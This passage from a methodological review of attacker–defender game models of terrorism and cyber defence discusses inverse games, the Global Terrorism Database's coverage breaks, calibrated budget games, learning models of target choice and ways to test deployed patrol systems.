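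An observer who assumes the wrong planning horizon can misjudge an attacker's goals even when the attacker is not hiding them. Suppose an attacker carries out a strike worth 3 now instead of preparing to strike a harder target in the next round. An observer who assumes that the attacker values both rounds equally will conclude that the harder target is worth at most 3 to the attacker. If the attacker actually gives the next round half as much weight, the target could be worth up to 6. A defender who made this mistake might leave the target unprotected if a more patient leader with the same goals took over.

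Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, estimated each player's discount factor along with its other goals. On average, this reduced the error in predicted paths by about 33 per cent compared with a model that weights all times equally. They tested the method on two simulated delivery robots and on a drone recording of two cars and two pedestrians at a German intersection, and also used it to plan a car's movements in a driving simulator. The recording shows real behaviour, but it covers only one interaction between people who were not trying to harm or deceive each other.

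Foresight can also be hard to identify. In the robot example, a wide range of discount factors fit almost equally well, as long as the two robots' factors were similar and above about 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues dealt with this by adding a preference for more farsighted estimates, so their result partly reflects that assumption.

Most inverse games also assume that the players know each other's objectives and only the observer does not. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, simulated two cars that block each other because each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes shared knowledge concludes that both drivers want to stay where they are, and mispredicts what they will do next. For linear-quadratic games, Khan and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error this assumption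 causes. The bound depends on how much the players' beliefs differ, and better estimates of the objectives alone cannot bring the error below it.

The misinformed attacker in the earlier table could be making a mistake of this kind. If it cannot watch the guard and thinks the defender values target 1 at 18 instead of 10, it will expect a defender who minimises the worst-case loss to guard that target 75 per cent of the time. It therefore tends to strike target 2, although it values target 1 more. A defender who concludes that the attacker is contrary will reduce the time spent guarding target 1 to one third. Once the attacker discovers this, it can strike target 1 and cause the defender an expected loss of 6.67.

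Khan and colleagues estimate each player's goal together with its beliefs about the other's goal. In the simulated lane change, the method at first inferred the wrong beliefs, because several explanations fitted the behavior of the blocked cars. When one car began to change lanes, the method recovered that driver's belief about the other. It only partly recovered the other driver's belief, which no longer affected how the cars moved once they had separated.

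## Testing the models against attack records and experiments

Once analysts have worked out what an attacker wants, they can calculate a defence, but they need data to check whether real attackers behave as the model assumes. Researchers use data in four ways, any of which they sometimes call validation. To illustrate a model, they put realistic numbers into it, as Shan and Zhuang did with property losses for 47 urban areas. To calibrate it, they choose the parameters that best reproduce past attacks. To test its predictions, they compare its forecasts with attacks they did not use to choose the parameters. The most demanding use is to show that a defence chosen with the model leads to smaller losses than the defence people would otherwise have used.

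A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model of ten cities with a separate attractiveness score for each can reproduce any division of past attacks among them, so a close fit is no evidence that it will predict the next attack. As with inverse games, a model that predicts attacks accurately under the present defences may still be a poor guide to choosing new ones. But a randomised patrol may reduce losses even if the model behind it predicts attacks badly, because attackers find a fixed routine easier to exploit.

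### The Global Terrorism Database

The best-known public record of attacks is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which holds more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains the database, and START (2025) lists it as the centre's most-accessed dataset of that year. According to START's *Using GTD*, an entry can have up to 120 attributes, about 75 of which suit statistical analysis. The attributes include the date, place, group, tactic, weapon, target and casualties, and whether the attack succeeded. The information comes entirely from public sources such as news archives, and START does not vouch for their accuracy.

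The database includes only intentional acts or threats of violence by someone other than a state. Each incident must also meet two of three criteria: a political, economic, religious or social goal; an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; and a breach of international humanitarian law. Users can apply a stricter definition by filtering the entries. The choice of definition affects any estimate of attackers' goals, because the looser one includes some insurgent attacks on military targets.

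Coverage stops in 2020 because START lost its funding after collecting part of the data for 2021, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Researchers can still download the data by filling in a form. START licenses the data for non-commercial research and forbids anyone to republish it without permission, even in the archives journals keep for checking published results. Anyone repeating a study therefore has to get a separate copy, which may differ from the original because START corrects entries as new information appears.

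Studies of recent attacks need another source. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), for example, uses the risk intelligence company Dragonfly's TerrorismTracker database, which begins in January 2007. Combining the two sources would give a longer series but add another break to a record that already has several.

The existing breaks come from changes in who collected the data and how. Pinkerton, a private security company, recorded attacks as they happened from 1970 to 1997 to advise American businesses on risk. It lost the index cards for 1993, so only national totals survive for that year. Researchers later reconstructed the records for 1998 to early 2008, after some of the news sources had disappeared. Another team covered attacks from April 2008, and START took over for attacks from November 2011 and improved the methods in 2012. START warns that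 changes in the number of attacks at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012 may partly reflect these differences in collection, and tells researchers to adjust for them. Shan and Zhuang's comparison of attacks with city security grants from 2004 to 2012 spans the last two of these dates.

A change in how attack data are collected can look like the effect of a defence. Suppose that attackers make 80 successful and 60 failed attacks every year. The old methods find all the successes but only 20 of the failures, because failures get less news coverage, so the recorded success rate is 80 per cent. Better methods then find 50 of the failures, and the recorded rate falls to 62 per cent. A city that installed new barriers that year would seem to have benefited from them, although only the data collection had changed. An analyst can correct for this by giving each period its own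 baseline, but only if the new methods improved coverage equally across countries and kinds of attack.

### What attack records leave out

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) includes attacks that failed but leaves out plots that police foiled and threats that nobody acted on, so it has no record of attacks that a defence deterred. The next table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter. A new barrier cuts a skilled attacker's chance of success from 90 to 70 per cent. It would cut an unskilled attacker's chance from 30 to 5 per cent, so unskilled attackers give up.

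| | Attempts before | Successes before | Attempts after | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 50 | 45 | 50 | 35 |
| Unskilled attackers | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| All attackers | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |

The barrier makes success less likely for everyone and prevents 25 successful attacks, yet the success rate in the record rises from 60 to 70 per cent. An analyst who estimated vulnerability from that rate would conclude the barrier made the site easier to attack. The fall in attempts suggests the opposite, but it has several possible explanations. The attackers may have given up, moved to another site, lost interest in this one or gone to prison before they could act.

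Past defences also distort estimates of what a target is worth to attackers. In the zero-sum game with one guard and two targets, worth 10 (target 1) and 6 (target 2), the attacker strikes target 1 only 37.5 per cent of the time because the guard is usually there. An analyst who inferred value from the number of attacks would conclude that target 1 is worth only 60 per cent as much as target 2, or 3.6 if target 2 is worth 6. Using those values, the defender would guard target 1 with probability 0.375 instead of 0.625. An attacker who noticed the change would always strike target 1, raising the defender's expected loss from 3.75 to 6.25.

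To correct this error, the analyst needs to know how well protected each target was at the time of each attack. START lists no attribute that describes this, and governments have good reasons to keep it secret. The most useful cases are those in which protection changed for reasons unrelated to the threat, such as a camera system breaking down, because the attackers' response shows how much the protection mattered to them.

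### Calibrated games and real budgets

In *Modeling a Multi-target Attacker-defender Game with Multiple Attack Types* (Zhang and Zhuang, 2019), the attacker chooses a method as well as a target. The seven methods include assassination, bombing, hijacking and hostage-taking. They differ in their chance of success, their consequences and how well defensive spending works against them. The defender moves first, dividing a limited budget among the targets to minimise the total expected loss.

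The choice of attack method matters because defending against one method may only lead the attacker to use another. Suppose that method A would cause an expected loss of 10 at some target and method B a loss of 7, and that each unit of defence reduces the loss from A by 1 but has no effect on B. In a model with only method A, four units of defence cut the loss to 6. If the attacker can also use B, the fourth unit leads the attacker to switch to B, and the loss stays at 7.

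Zhang and Zhuang estimated the parameters from historical data on attacks and defensive spending. They compared their allocation with one from a model with a single type of attack and with the grants that cities received under the federal Urban Area Security Initiative. Their allocation gave the lowest expected loss of the three. They also found that the loss depended heavily on how effective spending was against hijackings and bombings.

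This study calibrates a model, and its comparison with the real grants should not count as a test. The allocation that minimises the loss in a model cannot come out worse than others judged by the same model, but it can be worse in practice. In the earlier example with diminishing returns and targets worth 10 and 6, the best division of a budget of 2 has a calculated loss of 7.87, compared with 8 for an even split. If the analyst has the two values the wrong way round, that division actually loses 8.38, while the even split still loses 8. The real grants may well have been wasteful, but showing this would take evidence from outside the model, such as a forecast of attacks in later years.

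Mohtadi and Weber (2019), in *Terrorism risk and optimal policy response*, calibrated a game in which terrorists can replace conventional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. They used data to estimate how severity varies between attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, the effort behind it and the intrinsic difficulty of each type of attack. In the equilibrium, unconventional attacks are less likely and harder to carry out, but deadlier. The optimal government budget is weighted towards preventing them, and Mohtadi and Weber compared it with actual US spending.

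Modellers cannot observe how difficult an attack is, so they have to infer it from other evidence, including how rare such attacks are. Unconventional attacks may be rare because they are hard, because few groups want to make them, or because existing defences deter them. If deterrence is part of the reason they are rare, an estimate of "intrinsic" difficulty includes the effect of those defences. A government that relied on the estimate might cut the defences, expecting attacks to remain just as difficult.

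The other problem is how to extrapolate from ordinary attacks to catastrophes. In a later calibration, Mohtadi and Weber (2021), in *Catastrophe and Rational Policy*, point out that some heavy-tailed distributions have no mean, so a comparison of costs with expected benefits breaks down. They conclude that American counter-terrorism policy is rational and optimal where a Weibull distribution is the best predictor. A Weibull distribution can have a long tail, but its mean is always finite. The next table compares one with a power law, using parameters chosen so that the two agree on attacks of moderate size. If X is the number of deaths in an attack, the formulas are

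power law: P(X > x) = 1/x, for x of at least 1

Weibull: P(X > x) = exp(−(x/0.626)^0.301)

| Deaths exceed | Power law | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The average number of deaths per attack is about 5.7 under the Weibull distribution and infinite under the power law. A record of 1,000 attacks would do little to show which is right, because the chance that none of them killed more than 1,000 people is 90 per cent under the Weibull distribution and 37 per cent under the power law. A judgement that a government spends the right amount on preventing catastrophes can therefore depend on the estimated probability of very deadly attacks, for which there are almost no data.

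### A game fitted to emulated cyberattacks

Cyber security researchers can get a kind of data that terrorism researchers cannot, because a team can stage the same attack against many defences. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. For its ATT&CK Evaluations, a team copied the behaviour of a known hacking group, APT3, and recorded which commercial security products detected each step. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) used the results from twelve vendors to calibrate a game about a simplified attack on a power grid's control network.

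The attack has nine stages, and an attacker who reaches the last one can disrupt the grid. The model is a Markov chain in which a detected attacker returns to the first stage and tries again. Otherwise, the attacker moves to the next stage or, at the last stage, stays there. The probability of detection at each stage is the share of the twelve vendors whose products detected the corresponding step. Where a step had several parts, Outkin and colleagues used the highest share among them.

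They compared three defenders. The least capable responds only to known signs of an intrusion, a more capable one also responds to specific alerts, and the most capable can also interpret general alerts, which are more ambiguous. If dᵢ is the chance of detection at stage i, the chance that a single attempt gets past all the earlier stages is the product of (1 − dᵢ) over those stages. For the second defender in one version of the attack, this is (1 − 9/12) × (1 − 6/12) × (1 − 2/12) = 0.10. The table gives this chance for all three defenders, along with the long-run share of time that a persistent attacker spends in position.

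| Defender responds to | One attempt gets through | Share of time in position |
|---|---|---|
| Known signs only | 76% | 100% |
| Known signs and specific alerts | 10% | 5% |
| All of these and general alerts | 6% | 3% |

Outkin and colleagues report similar figures, with a share of about 2 per cent for the most capable defender. The least capable defender eventually loses control permanently, because it never detects an attacker who has reached the last stage.

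The most capable defender did worse against another version of the attack, with one attempt in five getting through, compared with about one in eighteen. Detection at the last stage was better, at 67 per cent instead of 42, but it was weaker at some of the earlier stages. Outkin and colleagues concluded that a defender should spread effort over the whole attack instead of relying on one strong step. In an earlier part of the study, based on expert estimates of the probabilities, improving detection at the last stage had reduced the attacker's time in position the most, because a successful attacker spends most of the time at that stage. The researchers warned that a defender who relied on last-stage detection would have no further chance to stop the attack if that detection failed.

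The detection probabilities can understate how often a persistent attacker goes undetected. If six of twelve products detect a step, a randomly chosen product has an even chance of detecting it. But the model gives each defender a new even chance at every attempt, so the probability of missing ten attempts in a row is less than one in a thousand. If each product gives the same result every time, half of the defenders will miss all ten attempts and the other half will detect every one. Multiplying the probabilities for successive stages raises a similar problem. If half of the products detect each of two steps, a quarter of attempts get past both when the results are independent, but half do when the same six products detect both steps.

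The team also emulated the attacks by following a plan written in advance, whereas a real intruder can change methods after a setback. The vendors took part to demonstrate their products. Outkin and colleagues assumed that any detection stops the attack completely, and they had no data on how long defenders take to respond to a logged event. The study shows how to combine results for single steps into an estimate for a whole attack, which is useful for calibration, but it does not compare that estimate with real intrusions.

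### Predicting attacks held back from the model

Jaspersen and Montibeller (2020), in *On the learning patterns and adaptive behavior of terrorist organizations*, went further and predicted choices that they had not used to fit their models. The attackers in these models learn from experience instead of calculating a best response. They used data on the targets that terrorist organisations chose to compare several reinforcement learning models, in which a choice becomes more likely after it brings good results. They measured the results of each choice by two objectives, renown and revenge.

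They concluded that a model with three features can represent how these organisations adapt. It uses total reinforcement, so the attraction of a type of target depends on the sum of past payoffs from it, not the average. It discounts information, so old payoffs count for less than new ones. Its choice probabilities follow a power rule, also called a Luce rule. In a standard version with two types of target, after each attack

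new Aᵢ = φ × old Aᵢ + the payoff, if the group has just attacked type i

P(i) = Aᵢᵏ ÷ (A₁ᵏ + A₂ᵏ)

where Aᵢ is the attraction of type i, φ is the share of old information that the group retains, and k measures how strongly it favours the more attractive type. Doubling all the payoffs leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so k does not depend on the scale of the payoffs, unlike the corresponding parameter of the logit model.

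Such a learner responds to a new defence differently from the attackers in most of the games. Suppose φ = 0.8, k = 2, and the attractions of types 1 and 2 are 12 and 6. The group then attacks type 1 with probability 144/180 = 0.8. Now suppose the defender protects type 1 so well that attacks on it bring no payoff. After one failure, both attractions shrink by a fifth, to 9.6 and 4.8, and the probability is still 0.8. Further failures don't change it, because discounting reduces both attractions in the same proportion.

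The group changes its behaviour only when it succeeds elsewhere. If its first attack after the defence changes succeeds against type 2 with a payoff of 3, the probability of attacking type 1 falls to 0.60. If the same success follows five failures, the probability falls to 0.32 because the old attractions have faded. A fully rational attacker who saw the new defence would have moved at once. Against a learner, the defender therefore has some time to protect type 2 before the attacks move there, and preventing the first success against it is especially valuable.

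Jaspersen and Montibeller report that the model's out-of-sample predictions were about as valid as those of learning models in laboratory studies. That is encouraging because laboratory researchers control the payoffs and know exactly what each participant has seen, while terrorism researchers have to reconstruct both. This result is the best evidence here that a model with explicit objectives can predict what real terrorist organisations do.

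A good score for the learning model is weaker evidence about the group's objectives. If every attack had a payoff of 1, the same formulas would simply tally the group's past choices, and the model would predict that the group will mostly carry on as before. Many organisations repeat past choices for reasons such as location and training. To find out how much renown and revenge contribute, an analyst could compare the full model with this tally on the same held-back attacks. A good score would also not show that groups reason about the defender's next move, because the model does not include such reasoning. Jaspersen and Montibeller suggest using their results to study how the two sides in a conflict might approach an equilibrium over time.

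Bang, Basuchoudhary and Mitra (2021), in *Validating Game-Theoretic Models of Terrorism*, used machine learning to predict how many attacks a country would suffer in five years. Their predictors were 69 variables averaged over the preceding five years, covering politics, social conflict, the economy and the armed forces. The attack data came from the GTD, and the full sample ran from 1975 to 2014. They fitted seven statistical methods to a random 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

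Accuracy was measured by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual numbers. The baseline forecast gave every country the sample average. Two methods that combine many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, had about 70 per cent less error than the baseline on the test data. A Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, did worse than the baseline.

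Squaring the errors gives most of the weight to the few countries with many attacks. If three countries have 0, 0 and 30 attacks, forecasting the average of 10 for each gives squared errors of 100, 100 and 400, so the violent country accounts for two-thirds of the total. A method can therefore score well by identifying the worst conflicts, even if it cannot tell which peaceful country is about to become dangerous.

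The strongest predictors were past assassinations and guerrilla warfare. The size of the armed forces and the military's role in politics also ranked high, while the quality of the bureaucracy and the conditions for investment added little predictive power. Bang and colleagues inferred that terrorism is better explained as a tactical choice in an unequal conflict than as a result of weak institutions. They also found nonlinear relationships. For example, as the number of military personnel rose, predicted attacks first fell and then rose. They saw these patterns as support for game models, in which a small change can move the players to another equilibrium.

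The three referees, whose reports the journal published, disagreed about the study. One wanted it published, and another called it a "fishing exercise" from which nobody could learn anything useful about terrorism. The third objected that some assassinations and guerrilla attacks may themselves be acts of terrorism, so the model partly predicts attacks from attacks. This referee also objected that the study did not account for changes in how the GTD was compiled, and that machine learning can reach similar accuracy with very different sets of variables. After the revision, the referee still considered the first two problems unresolved and doubted that the results could help anyone choose between theories.

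The objection about assassinations is serious because violence tends to persist. Bang and colleagues deliberately left out past terrorist attacks, which would have left little for the other variables to explain. But the number of attacks in the previous period is the obvious baseline, and a 70 per cent reduction from the overall average does not show that their method predicts better than that baseline. The random split also makes the test easier than real forecasting, since the methods could learn from later years to predict earlier ones.

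Bang and colleagues also argued that a variable that fails to predict terrorism is unlikely to cause it, so their method can at least eliminate theories. Attacker-defender games show how this reasoning can wrongly dismiss an effective defence when governments add more protection where the danger is greater. Suppose one country would suffer 20 attacks a year without protection and another would suffer 50. If their governments add enough protection to prevent 10 and 40 attacks respectively, each country suffers 10. The level of protection then does not predict the number of attacks, although removing it would bring 10 more attacks a year in the first country and 40 more in the second.

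The study predicts held-back data, but it does not test a particular game. An attacker-defender model forecasts which target an attacker will choose under a given defence, and a national total does not show which targets were chosen. Several theories could also produce the same curve. Attacks may rise with the size of an army because soldiers provoke or attract them, or because governments recruit more soldiers when they expect violence.

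### People in the role of the attacker

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researcher sets the defences and records every decision, including decisions not to attack. In *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions*, Kapadia, Unson and colleagues (2025) tested a game about soft targets, which are public places with little protection. The attacker in the game must get through several layers of defence to earn a reward. They recruited 454 American adults as participants through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

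Each participant decided whether to attack in each of 24 scenarios. The scenarios varied in the chance of success, the size of the reward and whether a signal showed that the first layer was defended. They formed four groups, one for each combination of defended or undefended target and low or high expected value, which matched four cases in the game.

The choices generally agreed with the model. Participants were more willing to attack when the target was undefended and had a higher expected value. They were less likely to attack a target with a large reward and a low chance of success than one with a smaller reward and a higher chance. People who described themselves as risk-takers attacked significantly more often than others.

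The participants' preference for likelier rewards is consistent with risk aversion, whereas Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggested modelling terrorist leaders as risk-seeking. If they are right, ordinary participants may choose an easy, modest target where terrorist leaders would choose a difficult, spectacular one.

Predicting the direction of these effects is also a fairly weak test of a game. A participant who attacked whenever the chance of success seemed better than even would also prefer undefended targets and likelier rewards, without thinking about the defender at all. A stricter test would compare how accurately the game and simple rules like this one predict the share of people who attack in scenarios not used to fit them.

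Kapadia and colleagues call the game validated and suggest that it can help identify where threats are most likely. The experiment supports the claim of validation only for ordinary people in a simplified task. The scenarios stated the chances and rewards, which a real attacker would have to estimate, and nobody who chose to attack risked prison or death. Real attackers are also a tiny and unusual part of any population. The difference between risk-takers and others suggests that an average over ordinary adults could underestimate how often such people would attack. The experiment also did not test the defender's side, so it does not show that following the game's advice would reduce losses.

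### Evidence from deployed systems

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* notes that several real security applications already used game-solving algorithms, generally with a defender who commits first to a randomised plan. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, introduced in the port of Boston in 2011, schedules patrols this way. Its developers compared its schedules with earlier ones drawn up by people and asked a team of mock attackers to assess the change.

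Such comparisons can show that patrols have become less predictable or cover important sites more often, but not that there are fewer attacks. Inferring fewer attacks from these changes depends on the model's assumptions about attackers, such as that only one target will be attacked. In many games with this assumption, the best plan against an attacker who has watched the patrols is also an equilibrium plan against one who has not, so the defender need not know which kind of attacker it faces. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* shows that the two plans can differ when an attacker can strike several targets at once. Mock attackers can find weaknesses that the designers missed, but they are usually security professionals with their own ideas about what an attacker wants.

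Real attacks are too rare at any one site for counting them to be a useful test, though it would be a more direct one. Suppose that an unprotected port would suffer one attack every 50 years on average, and that better patrols halve the rate. The chance of a decade without an attack is then 82 per cent without the patrols and 90 per cent with them. Someone who initially gave the patrols a 50 per cent chance of working would raise that only to about 52.5 per cent after ten years without an attack.

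Comparing many ports would help, but not enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the halved rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need a total of about 2,300 years of data from ports with the new patrols and another 2,300 from ports without them. With 50 ports in each group, collecting the data would take about 46 years, and the attackers and their goals would change in that time.

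The new patrols would also have to be assigned to ports at random, because agencies normally introduce a new system where they see the greatest danger or where local managers are most willing to try it, and either could affect the number of attacks. Comparing one port before and after the change has a similar weakness, because a group may have collapsed or the police may have become more effective in the meantime.

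Randomly assigning patrols to ports can still give misleading results if attackers move between ports. Suppose that patrols protect 50 ports and leave another 50 unprotected. Each group would normally suffer 20 attacks, but the patrols drive half of the attacks on the protected ports to the others. The protected ports then suffer 10 attacks and the unprotected ones 30. Researchers comparing the two groups might conclude that patrols prevent two-thirds of attacks, although the total is still 40. To avoid this error, they could assign patrols to whole regions that attackers are unlikely to leave, and count the losses everywhere in each region.

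Offences that happen every day are better suited to such trials. An agency that deals with fare evasion, smuggling or attempts to break into computer accounts could use schedules from a game on randomly chosen weeks and its usual schedules on the rest, then compare the losses over months instead of decades. The changes of schedule would have to be far enough apart for offenders to notice each one, because a game that assumes attackers watch the defence cannot be tested properly until they have had time to watch it. Such a trial could establish that the schedules reduce those offences, but applying the result to terrorism would still mean assuming that terrorists respond to patrols in much the same way as smugglers or fare evaders.
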